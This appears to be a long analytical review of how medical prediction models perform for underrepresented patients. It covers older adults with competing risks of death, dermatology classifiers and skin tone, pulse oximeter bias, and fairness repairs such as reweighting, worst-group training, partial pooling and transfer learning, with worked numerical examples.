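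*Derivation and Validation of Prediction Models for Prolonged Length of Stay* presents models for older people with type 2 diabetes and reports separate results for those over 84. In one outside dataset, the AUC for predicting a long hospital stay was 0.741 (0.689 to 0.792) for patients under 75 and 0.785 (0.658 to 0.912) for those over 84. In another, it was 0.726 (0.644 to 0.808) for the younger group and 0.645 (0.478 to 0.812) for the older group. Prediction was better for the oldest patients in one dataset and worse in the other, but the intervals for these patients are too wide to support either conclusion.

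These intervals are wide because the researchers tested the models on few patients. The intervals don't measure the variance of individual predictions. To measure that variance, researchers would have to retrain the model repeatedly or calculate effective sample sizes by age.

### Cardiovascular risk and deaths from other causes

In long-term predictions for older adults, a model can be biased because many people die of something else before the event it predicts. Suppose an 85-year-old has a yearly rate of 4% for a heart attack or stroke and 6% for death from other causes, and both rates stay constant. (These rates are invented.) A model that ignores the other deaths gives a ten-year cardiovascular risk of

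1 − e^(−0.04 × 10) = 33%

The true risk is lower, because people who die of cancer in the third year can't have a stroke in the seventh:

(0.04 / 0.10) × (1 − e^(−0.10 × 10)) = 25%

For a 50-year-old with rates of 0.4% and 0.2%, both calculations give 3.9%, so a developer who tested the simpler model only on people in their fifties would find almost nothing wrong with it. For 85-year-olds, it predicts 30% too many events, and recruiting more of them would not fix this unless the developer also changed the calculation. The average squared error would barely show the problem, because the squared bias is 0.006 and the noise is 0.19.

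Deaths from causes other than cardiovascular disease are too common to ignore. During the validation of LIFE-CVD2, 65,867 people died of such causes and 61,311 had a cardiovascular event. *Managing Hypercholesterolemia in Adults Older Than 75 years* lists the Pooled Cohort Equations among the calculators that do not adjust for these deaths.

SCORE2-OP is a separate model for older people, meant to solve this problem. Its developers used only data from people aged 65 and over, so the weights of blood pressure, smoking and other risk factors don't also have to suit 45-year-olds. The sample is about one twenty-fourth the size of SCORE2's, which raises the variance, though probably not by much for most patients. As a rough guide, a linear regression with ten parameters and 28,503 people has a typical effective sample size of about 2,850, by Thomassen and colleagues' formula. The effective sample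 size could be much lower for an 89-year-old with extreme values.

It is harder to establish whether the separate model predicts better. Researchers would need to apply SCORE2-OP and SCORE2 to the same older people and check which model's predicted risks are closer to the observed frequency of events. Comparing the AUC of SCORE2-OP at ages 70 to 89 with that of SCORE2 at 40 to 69 would be misleading, because the two groups differ in how much age and the other risk factors vary. *SCORE2‐Older Persons (SCORE2‐OP)* compares observed with expected events in a French cohort, allowing for deaths from other causes, and then tests whether adding daytime sleepiness improves the predictions. This design can show whether SCORE2-OP is accurate in France, but it doesn't include a general model for comparison.

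Even if SCORE2-OP performed better, older people might not need their own model. LIFE-CVD2 is a single model for a wide range of ages, and it predicts deaths from other causes as well as cardiovascular events. Its ten-year cardiovascular predictions agreed well with the observed risks in two large cohorts, though it somewhat overestimated deaths from other causes in one of them. If it is equally well calibrated among people over 70, most of the benefit of a separate model may come from accounting for these other deaths, which a general model can also do.

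## Darker skin: dermatology models and pulse oximeters

Older adults are common in many hospital datasets, but people with darker skin are scarce in most public collections of skin images. Dermatology is therefore a better test of the idea that models fail because their training data include too few similar patients. If that is right, adding images of darker skin should close the accuracy gap even if the training data don't change in any other way.

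### Skin-type scales and image collections

Dermatologists usually describe skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, whose six types run from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The scale records how easily skin burns or tans in sunlight. Researchers often treat it as a measure of colour, but it agrees poorly with instrument measurements, as Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*. The newer Monk scale has ten shades and classifies skin by how it looks.

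Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024), in *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, reviewed 54 public collections of skin lesion images and found that only three gave patients' skin types. The largest of these, Fitzpatrick 17k, has 16,012 images with a known type, of which only 635 (4%) show type VI. *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED) using machine learning* counted 2,168 (13.5%) that show type V or VI. In PAD-UFES-20, one image out of 1,494 shows type VI. Diverse Dermatology Images is much smaller, but almost a third of its images show type V or VI.

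### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues built this third collection for *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022). It contains 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 207 show dark skin (types V and VI), 208 show light skin (types I and II), and 241 show types III and IV. There are 48 images of cancers in the dark-skin group and 49 in the light-skin group. The researchers matched these two groups by age, sex, date and, where possible, diagnosis.

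They tested three models that classify lesions as benign or malignant. ModelDerm was trained on images of white and Asian patients, and the other two, DeepDerm and HAM 10000, on images of mostly white patients. Three dermatologists judged the same photographs. The table gives AUCs for all diseases and for common diseases only.

| | Light skin, all | Dark skin, all | Light skin, common | Dark skin, common |
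|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

All three models did worse on dark skin, but they also did badly on light skin. Their AUCs had been between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original test data. DeepDerm's AUC fell by 0.27 on light skin, from 0.88 to 0.61, and was another 0.11 lower on dark skin. Doctors biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so the benign ones in this collection of biopsied lesions are unusually hard to tell from cancers. HAM 10000 was also trained only on images from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors hold against the skin, and not on ordinary photographs.

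DeepDerm detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. It wrongly flagged 62% of benign lesions on light skin and 32% on dark skin. Its AUC on dark skin is 0.50, no better than chance, so lowering the threshold there would catch more cancers but wouldn't make the model useful.

Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 by training them further on 60% of the Stanford images. They tested the models on another 20% and repeated the process with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's average AUC rose to 0.72 for light skin and 0.74 for dark skin, and HAM 10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. The gap had closed, although each training set contained only about 29 cancers on dark skin.

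Fine-tuning raised the AUC for dark skin to the level for light skin, which is good evidence that photographs of dark skin don't simply contain less information about cancer. The evidence that images of dark skin closed the gap is weaker, because the new images also differed from the old ones in other ways. They were all ordinary photographs rather than dermatoscope images or a mix of the two, they included more uncommon diseases, and they had a biopsy result for every lesion. DeepDerm's AUC for light skin also rose, by 0.11, which a shortage of dark skin in the original data can't explain.

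To isolate the effect of skin tone, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on light-skin images and another on the same number of dark-skin images, with the same diseases, cameras and labels in both sets, then test both copies on dark skin. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) reports a partial version of this experiment, in which the training images came from only one end of the Fitzpatrick scale. For neutrophilic dermatoses, a group of inflammatory diseases, a model trained on light skin correctly classified 24% of images of the darkest skin and 31% of images of intermediate skin. For psoriasis, it did better on the darkest skin (75%) than on intermediate skin (50%). If a lack of similar skin in the training images were the only problem, accuracy should have been lower for the darkest skin in both diseases.

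### Different cancers on light and dark skin

A flaw in the Stanford collection's matching affects every study that uses the collection. The researchers could not always find a light-skinned patient with the same diagnosis, so they sometimes substituted a similar kind of lesion. As a result, 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were common types, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin.

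When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, the difference in AUC between light and dark skin disappeared for ModelDerm and for the dermatologists. It remained for DeepDerm and HAM 10000, but the estimates are rough because there were only 16 cancers on dark skin. The 95% interval for HAM 10000's AUC on dark skin runs from 0.47 to 0.77, which includes its AUC on light skin.

The same difference in cancers probably explains much of a 2026 result. Bhagwat and colleagues gave the 656 photographs to two general-purpose models, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each for its three most likely diagnoses. A response scored 3 points if the correct diagnosis came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if missing. The table shows the average scores for cancers, next to the number of common types in each group.

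| Skin type | Cancers | Common types | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 49 | 42 | 1.37 | 2.10 |
| III–IV | 74 | 65 | 1.45 | 2.09 |
| V–VI | 48 | 16 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

If skin tone made no difference, and Gemini averaged 2.45 points on common cancers and zero on uncommon ones, its averages for the three groups would be 2.10, 2.15 and 0.82, close to the actual scores. For ChatGPT, averages of 1.56 on common cancers and 0.26 on uncommon ones would give 1.37, 1.40 and 0.69. These values show that the mix of cancers could produce nearly all of the gap, but they don't prove that skin tone had no effect, because they were chosen to fit the scores. Separate scores for common and uncommon cancers would show whether it did, and Bhagwat and colleagues call for research into which diagnoses are responsible.

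Scores for benign lesions also suggest that dark skin was not the main difficulty. ChatGPT averaged 1.02 on dark skin and 0.78 on light skin, though the difference could be due to chance. For benign and malignant lesions combined, it averaged 0.94 on dark skin and 0.92 on light skin. An auditor who looked only at these overall scores would have found the two groups nearly equal, even though the model scored half as well on cancers in dark skin as in light skin.

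Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly improve their diagnoses. When the researchers labelled light skin as dark or vice versa, ChatGPT dropped the correct cancer from its list in ten cases and added it in two. Neither model was reliable for patients of any skin type. Without a skin-type label, ChatGPT listed a cancer for 57% of the benign lesions and Gemini for 77%.

### Specialized models and deployed tools

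Recent models trained specifically for dermatology often show little or no difference in accuracy between skin types. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained PanDerm, described in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, on more than two million images from 11 institutions. Its overall accuracy was consistent across skin tones even though they had not deliberately balanced the training data. They caution that they mainly checked overall accuracy rather than accuracy for each disease, so they could have missed a problem like ChatGPT's. They also note that a model can be equally accurate across skin tones and still lead to unequal results when doctors use it.

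*DermINO* (2025) also reports stable performance across all six Fitzpatrick types. In *Skin-R1* (2025), accuracy was 53% for type I, 46% for type II, 55% for type III and 48% for type VI, so it did not fall steadily as skin became darker. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that on Fitzpatrick 17k its model scored worst on type I, at 41%, while another medical model, MedGemma 1.5, scored worst on type VI, at 28%.

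These three evaluations all use Fitzpatrick 17k or a version of it, and more than 30% of that collection's disease labels are wrong, according to *FEDD* (2023). Equal accuracy on it therefore means equal agreement with unreliable labels. On the Stanford images, SkinGPT-R1's accuracy for its worst group was 7.1%. Its paper presents this as a fivefold improvement over an older model's 1.4%, but a model with such low accuracy is no use to those patients.

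*Predictive Representativity* (2025) reported that a skin-cancer classifier had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.95 for lighter skin and 0.75 for darker skin. This measure rises with the share of lesions that are malignant, so the comparison is fair only if that share is similar in both groups. The result can also depend on how patients are grouped. In an earlier study, *Use of convolutional neural networks in skin lesion analysis*, an image model had an AUC of 0.80 for light skin and 0.76 for medium or dark skin, but 0.78 for white patients and 0.90 for non-white patients.

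Almost all of these comparisons involve few cancers on dark skin. The Stanford collection has 48, so a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) found that the best of three inexpensive general models roughly matched individual dermatologists on the strictest measures of agreement. But only about 18 of their 78 cases came from people who reported type V or VI skin, too few to compare skin types.

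In January 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device that uses light to assess suspicious lesions. The agency required the manufacturer to do further testing that included groups with few melanomas in the original studies.

### Adding rare diseases instead of darker skin

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, come closest to testing which new images help. They tested a Google model, trained on 41,290 cases, on patients from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its errors were associated with certain types of disease but not with skin type. However, only 63 patients had type V or VI skin, so the study could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points.

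The researchers then adapted the model in several ways. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was among its top three.

| Change to the model | Photographs by clinicians | Photographs by patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Scores recalibrated to the clinics' mix of diseases | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrained with a random fifth of the clinics' cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrained with a fifth chosen to favour diseases rare in the original data | 83.7% | 80.2% |

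Recalibration, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried on skin photographs, required no retraining. The last two rows are more informative about the cause, because both sets of new cases came from the same clinics in similar numbers and differed mainly in which diseases they showed. For clinicians' photographs, the random cases raised accuracy by 1.6 points and the targeted cases by 11.1. This suggests that the model lacked images of particular diseases. Collecting more images of the usual diseases on darker skin might therefore help little.

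Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They kept the internal features of four models fixed and trained a simple classifier on them. For a model specialized in skin cancer, average accuracy across categories was 0.62 on familiar cancer images but 0.21 on a collection of mostly rashes, infections and other conditions. On the Stanford images, the largest difference between skin-tone groups was 0.14 for this model and ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across all four.

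These numbers are not directly comparable, because the first task had eight categories, the second had seven and the Stanford task had two, and the images of rashes came from different cameras. The estimate for skin tone is also too noisy to be useful. It is the difference between the best and worst of three groups, each with 55 to 77 test images and perhaps 17 cancers. By a rough calculation, the best and worst groups would typically differ by about 0.1 even if skin tone had no effect. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin and another model did worst on the darkest, as one would expect from chance. The study supports the claim that unfamiliar diseases cause large errors, but it can't show that the effect of skin tone is small.

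### Contrast, image quality and labels

A dark lesion can be harder to see on dark skin. To test whether this affects models, *DDI-CoCo* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the colour contrast between each lesion in the Stanford collection and the surrounding skin. Models trained on a standard cancer collection did better when the contrast was high. The performance gap between light and dark skin was clear in low-contrast images and almost absent in high-contrast ones.

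However, low contrast affected 55% of the images of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin, so a difference in contrast between the groups can't explain the gap. The models had more trouble with low contrast when the skin was also dark. After fine-tuning on 80% of the collection, three models had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.81 for light skin and 0.83 to 0.90 for dark skin, so even the low-contrast images must have contained useful information that the models had not previously learned to use.

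Poor photographs probably don't explain the gap in this collection, because Daneshjou and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the images of light and dark skin. Image quality could matter more in other collections, since ordinary cameras may handle colour differently on dark skin, where redness is also harder to photograph.

Labels are a more serious problem, because many collections use diagnoses that dermatologists made from photographs, without a biopsy. The three dermatologists in the Stanford study, deciding by majority vote, recognized 84% of cancers on light skin but only 40% on dark skin. Even among common diseases, the figures were 93% and 62%.

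If a developer had used these votes as labels for the 207 images of dark skin, about 29 of the 48 cancers would have been labelled benign, and about 33 of the 159 benign lesions would have been labelled malignant. A model that learned these labels perfectly would miss about 29 cancers. Trained on ten times as many images labelled the same way, it would learn the same mistakes more precisely. It would also get a perfect score on a test that used the same kind of label. To notice and correct the error, the developer needs biopsy results for at least a sample of the images.

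### Pulse oximeters

Pulse oximeters introduce error before the data reaches any model. The device clips onto a finger, measures how much red and infrared light passes through, and uses this to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and readings tend to be too high in people with darker skin.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with tests of arterial blood taken within ten minutes. Doctors would usually find an oximeter reading of 92 to 96% acceptable. But at the University of Michigan's hospital, the blood test showed a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88%, for 11.7% of these readings in Black patients and 3.6% in White patients. In data from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Fawzy and colleagues (2022) later found that, because of overestimated readings, doctors were late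 to recognize that some patients with COVID-19 qualified for treatment, or never recognized it, and that this happened more often with Black and Hispanic patients than with White ones.

Suppose a model predicts deterioration from pulse oximeter readings, and the device is accurate for patients with lighter skin but reads three points too high for those with darker skin. A reading of 94% then means a true oxygen level of 94% for the first group and 91% for the second. Suppose also that the risk of deterioration is 10% at a true level of 94% and 20% at 91%. The table shows what the model would learn to predict for a reading of 94%.

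| Training data | Prediction, lighter skin | Prediction, darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% darker skin, skin tone not recorded | 11% | 11% |
| 50% darker skin, skin tone not recorded | 15% | 15% |
| Either mix, skin tone recorded | 10% | 20% |

When a model has no measurement of skin tone, recruiting more patients with darker skin moves its single prediction closer to their true risk, but the prediction stays too low for them and becomes less accurate for everyone else. A model with that measurement can learn to correct for skin tone, and data from more patients with darker skin let it estimate the correction more precisely.

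Real errors are less regular than this. In the Michigan data, when Black patients' readings were between 92 and 96%, their true oxygen level was at least 88% in 88% of cases. Subtracting the same amount from every Black patient's reading would therefore cause unnecessary alarms for some patients and still miss low oxygen in others. Race is also a poor substitute for skin tone, which varies widely among people of the same race. A larger dataset can't remove the unpredictable part of the error.

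A better sensor could reduce errors on darker skin. Alipour and colleagues cite a study in which the Apple Watch measured oxygen consistently across skin types. The FDA's 2013 guidance asked manufacturers to test oximeters on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever was larger. In a January 2025 draft, the agency proposed testing at least 150 people and using the Monk scale to make sure they cover a wide range of skin tones.

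The error is hardest to detect when a hospital uses oximeter readings both as a feature and as the outcome to predict. A model trained to predict a reading below 88% would learn to miss patients whose true oxygen level is low but whose reading is not. If the hospital tested the model against other oximeter readings, it would count those misses as correct predictions. Even if the data included skin tone, the model could not learn to correct the error, because the data contain no arterial blood tests showing the true levels.

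## Whether reweighting, more data or separate models repair the gap

Each explanation for why models fail unusual patients suggests a different repair, so trying the repairs helps test the explanations. If models fail because training minimises average error, giving unusual patients more weight should help them. If the training data include too few similar patients, developers need to recruit more of them or learn about them indirectly from others. If the data lack relevant information about these patients, neither repair should do much without a new measurement. On the sceptical view, a group may also be too small for anyone to tell whether a repair has worked.

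### What weights cost, and when they do nothing

Suppose a developer has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are unusual, and wants the two groups to count equally. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 19, since 50 × 19 = 950. Some parts of the model, such as the effect of smoking, may be the same in both groups, and the developer estimates them from everyone. For these shared parameters, the weighted data are only about as precise as a smaller number of equally weighted patients:

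(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,900² / 19,000 = 190

The standard error more than doubles, even for the unusual patients, because their predictions also depend on the shared parameters. Weighting helps them only if it reduces bias more than it increases variance.

Weights can also have no effect. A large neural network may have enough parameters to fit every training patient perfectly, with zero loss. Multiplying zero by any weight gives zero, so a network that minimizes the unweighted loss also minimizes the weighted one. Similarly, a straight line fitted to two points passes through both, whatever their weights. The network's errors on new patients depend on how it interpolates between the training patients, and weights can affect that only indirectly, by changing the path that training takes.

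Reweighting regains its effect if the developer keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by penalizing large parameters. Another method is to train the network in the ordinary way, then retrain only its last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that this method assumes ordinary training has already learned useful features, so it can't help if the network never learned what distinguishes the unusual patients.

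### Training for the worst-off group

With fixed weights, the developer decides in advance how much each group should count. Worst-group training adjusts the weights as it goes. It looks for the model f that minimizes

largest of L₁(f), L₂(f), …, L_G(f)

where L₁(f) is the average loss in group 1, and so on for all G groups. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), which cites Sagawa and colleagues (2020) and Duchi and Namkoong (2021) for the method, explains that it also protects against changes in the mix of patients. The worst possible mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so a model that does tolerably well there does at least as well on average in any other mix of the same groups.

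Training alternates between two steps. The first multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one. The second changes the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, a step size of 1 changes their weights to 0.40 and 0.60.

The group with the highest loss may simply have the most noise. In the earlier example, a model must give a single prediction to common patients with a true mean of 100 and rare patients with a true mean of 120. If the noise is the same in both groups, worst-group training gives a prediction of 110. If the noise is 100 for common patients and 600 for rare ones, the prediction is 120. This matches the rare group's mean, so their remaining loss of 600 is all noise, but the common patients' loss rises to 500. If the two noise values are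 swapped, the prediction is 100, and the rare patients do slightly worse than under ordinary training, which gives 101.

Worst-group training concentrates on the group with the highest loss, but loss depends heavily on how common the outcome is. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied Stanford patients, of whom 4.1% died in hospital at ages 75 to 89 and 0.6% at ages 30 to 44. It used the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A model that predicted only each age group's death rate would have an average log loss of 0.17 for the older patients and 0.04 for the younger ones. Worst-group training would therefore concentrate on the older patients even if the model's predictions for them could not be improved. One variant that Pfohl and colleagues tested subtracts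 this baseline from each group's loss.

Worst-group training also requires the developer to name the groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that when the list is incomplete, the method can leave some omitted group no better off, or even worse off, than under ordinary training. Patients in sparse regions are especially likely to be missing from the list, because they may be unusual through a combination of ordinary values that nobody thought to name.

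Some methods try to find the groups automatically. *Beyond Metadata* describes one, Just Train Twice, which trains a model briefly and treats the examples it misclassifies as a stand-in for the minority. In medicine, many of these examples would be ordinary patients with unlikely outcomes. If 2% of patients with certain features die, a good model classifies every patient with those features as a survivor, so the ones it misclassifies are those who died. Giving them extra weight would inflate the predicted risk of everyone who resembles them.

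### Comparisons with ordinary training

Pfohl and colleagues compared these repairs on five prediction tasks. Three used records of 212,140 Stanford inpatients to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. The other two used records of 21,139 patients from one database and 30,680 from another to predict death in intensive care. The researchers grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. They tried training a separate model for each group, balancing the samples, five training methods meant to improve results for the worst-off group, and choosing among ordinary models by their results for that group.

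Ordinary training on all the data usually did best, both overall and for each group. Its AUC for predicting deaths at Stanford was 0.827. Where other methods did better, they mostly improved calibration slightly. Balanced sampling cut the average calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030, and separate models cut it by about 0.003 for patients aged 18 to 29 and for those aged 30 to 44. When the groups were age bands, worst-group training reduced the AUC and worsened calibration, particularly for younger patients. No method improved on ordinary training for predicting readmission.

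These results suggest that the averaged objective is not the main cause of the gaps in these datasets, but the evidence is weaker for very rare patients. The smallest group at Stanford, Black patients, still had 8,189 members. About 163 of them died, which leaves roughly 40 deaths in the test data, so the study could have missed a modest improvement in AUC. Pfohl and colleagues also note that they mostly used flexible models and large datasets, and that the repairs might help more with simpler models, smaller cohorts or more extreme imbalance. This fits the theory, in which weights matter most when a model can't represent the true relationship between predictors and outcome in every group.

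Results are similar for medical images. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. They compared ordinary training with ten alternatives, including resampling, worst-group training and several methods that remove information about age, sex or race. None was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, the worst-off group's AUC or the gap between groups. The result also held on images from a different source.

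A method that shows no significant benefit across ten datasets may still work in some cases. Zong and colleagues suggest that gaps have several causes, such as unequal group sizes, wrong labels and misleading patterns, while most methods address only one. SWAD, the highest-ranked method, averages the network's parameters over many points in training, which makes the result less sensitive to small changes. It was not designed for any particular group. Methods of this kind often improved predictions for every group, but they sometimes widened the gap because the group that already had better predictions gained more.

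A simpler change did help in experiments by Zong and colleagues. Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one with the best average performance. Zong and colleagues first discarded any version that another version could improve on for some group without harming the rest. From those left, they kept the one with the best AUC for the worst-off group. When they ranked three ways of choosing by the worst-off group's AUC, this one had an average rank of about 1.5, compared with about 2.5 for the usual way, and it didn't significantly reduce the overall AUC. In the Stanford data, choosing by the worst-off group's AUC raised the overall AUC by 0.007 but did not raise the worst-off group's, and it made calibration worse.

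Later benchmarks have mostly produced similar results. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested a dozen methods on seven image datasets, two of them of skin lesions. The researchers required that no group do worse than under ordinary training, which rules out closing a gap by harming the better-off group. Most methods did not reliably beat carefully tuned ordinary training, and the choice of optimizer and learning rate affected the gaps considerably. The exception, a form of data augmentation that trains the model on altered copies of the images, consistently narrowed the gaps without reducing accuracy.

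Some repairs did harm without making groups more equal. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* compares six strategies and finds no significant difference among them in how much the AUC varied between groups (p = 0.32). The worst-off group's AUC did differ significantly among the strategies, and it was lowest for one of the methods that try to remove signs of age and sex from the images. Zong and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods that equalize performance usually did so by worsening predictions for the better-off group, and often for both groups.

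### Adding patients

Adding the right patients has a better record. Subbaswamy and colleagues, Rikhye and colleagues, and Daneshjou and colleagues all improved their models' predictions this way. But they added cases they already had, so their results don't show how much a hospital would gain by recruiting new patients, or what recruiting them would cost.

*Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities* (Gao and Cui, 2020) used simulated cancer patients to separate the effect of group size from the effect of differences between groups. The table shows when the larger group's AUC was more than 0.05 higher than the smaller group's.

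| Group sizes | Distribution of features and outcomes | Gap with one model for everyone | Gap with separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Different | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal | Same | No | Yes |
| Equal | Different | No | No |
| Equal | Same | No | No |

A single model for everyone predicted less well for the smaller group only if that group also differed from the larger one. This supports a combination of two views, since having few similar patients did harm only when the other patients were a poor guide.

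Gao and Cui conclude that recruiting more minority patients is the ultimate solution. But a single model can be equally wrong for both groups, so equal performance in the third row does not mean that both get good predictions.

Adding patients from a rare group can make predictions worse for the common group if the model's form is too rigid to fit both. Do, Nandi and colleagues simulated this in *A Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations* (2021), with a common group of 500 patients and a rare group that grew from 50 to 300. The groups shared only half of the features that affected their outcomes. As the rare group grew, its AUC rose, but the common group's AUC fell unless the model gave each group its own coefficients.

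Pretraining on very large and varied datasets could expose a model to more unusual patients, but there is little evidence that it narrows gaps between groups. Tan and colleagues found that large models trained on both images and text had higher average accuracy than smaller image models but still performed unequally across groups. Enlarging a model usually helped less than changing its design or training. *EHR2Path* (2025), which describes a model that predicts how a hospital patient's condition will develop, reports similar performance for rare and common conditions, with somewhat more variation by age. These results are encouraging, but without the same comparison for an older model, they don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

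### Partial pooling

A developer who can't recruit more patients can still choose how much a small group's predictions rely on everyone else's data. A model that doesn't account for group membership may be biased for the small group, while a separate model for that group has high variance. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average blood pressure in one group. Let t be the variance of the true averages between groups, s the variance between patients within a group, and n the number of patients in this group. The group's own average has a variance of s/n. The overall average, if the developer knows it precisely, typically misses the group's true average by a squared distance of t. The best combination weights the two in inverse proportion to these errors, so the group's own average gets a weight of

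t / (t + s/n)

and the overall average gets the rest. The table uses invented values of t = 25 and s = 100.

| Patients in the group | Weight of the group's own average | Squared error, overall average only | Squared error, own average only | Squared error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 25 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 25 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 25 | 1 | 0.96 |

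If the overall average is 130 and four patients in the group average 146, the partial pooling estimate is 138. With 100 patients and the same averages, it is 145.4. Partial pooling is more accurate than both alternatives at every group size, and it helps most when the group is small.

However, these errors are averages over groups, so they can hide a large error for an unusual group. If a group's true average is 20 units above the overall one, four times the typical distance, the partially pooled estimate from four patients will be about 10 units too low on average. Its expected squared error is about 106, compared with 25 for the group's own average. Partial pooling therefore works well for most small groups but can work badly for the most unusual ones. The developer also has to estimate t, which is difficult with only a few groups.

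### Separate, joint and transferred models

Do and colleagues applied a similar idea to 11,594 people aged 50 and over who had COVID-19, of whom 1,242 died. Each age band had its own coefficients for 82 features, but the method penalized both unequal error rates and differences in coefficients between bands. The table gives AUCs for this joint model, separate models, a pooled model for everyone, and a pooled model with a penalty on unequal error rates.

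| Model | 50–64 | 65–74 | 75–84 | 85 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.838 | 0.773 | 0.709 | 0.649 |
| Pooled | 0.855 | 0.786 | 0.735 | 0.659 |
| Pooled, equalized | 0.847 | 0.774 | 0.728 | 0.660 |
| Joint | 0.852 | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.672 |

Separate models did worst in every age band, even the largest, which had 5,905 patients. Equalizing the pooled model lowered the AUC in the three younger bands and raised it by only 0.001 in the oldest. The joint model did slightly better than the pooled one in the three older bands, by 0.013 at most, and slightly worse in the youngest. No method removed the decline in AUC with age, which probably has more to do with how hard it is to rank people who are all at high risk. The results from Do and colleagues are averages over ten splits of the data, reported without confidence intervals, and each test set included only about 280 people over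 85.

The coefficients show how sharing data can help. Only 0.6% of patients aged 50 to 64 had dementia, too few for the separate model to detect an effect. The joint model found a similar effect of dementia in every age band. It also allowed for real differences between age bands. A higher body mass index went with a higher risk of death in patients under 75, but this association weakened and then reversed in older patients, for whom low weight is often a sign of frailty.

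In transfer learning, the developer trains a model on the larger group, then adapts it to the smaller one. Gao and Cui tested this on 224 prediction tasks for cancer patients of European and African ancestry, with African Americans making up a median of 12% of patients. A single model for everyone had a mean AUC of 0.73 for European Americans and 0.67 for African Americans. Training a separate model for each group lowered these figures to 0.71 and 0.58, which widened the gap. Transfer learning raised the African American figure to 0.69, closing about a third of the gap left by the single model.

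Gao and Cui also report that transfer learning narrowed 125 of the 142 gaps larger than 0.05. This count overstates the method's benefit, because they measured each original gap from the average of the single and separate models' AUCs. The separate models did so badly for African Americans that beating this average was fairly easy. The gain of 0.02 over the single model is a better measure of that benefit. Some tasks also had as few as five African American patients with one of the two outcomes.

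Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) report much larger gains from age- and race-specific models in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*. Their four tasks included predicting death in intensive care and five-year breast cancer survival. To build a model for Black patients in intensive care, for example, they kept everyone's records and copied those of Black patients who had died up to 19 times. Recall, here the share of deaths that a model predicts, rose by as much as 38% in small groups. For patients aged 90 and over in intensive care, it rose from 0.51 to 0.66.

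For Asian patients with breast cancer, the model built for them had a recall of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the original model, 0.55 for the model for Black patients and 0.58 for the model for Hispanic patients. Across the four tasks, 16 of the 24 group-specific models had the highest recall for their own group.

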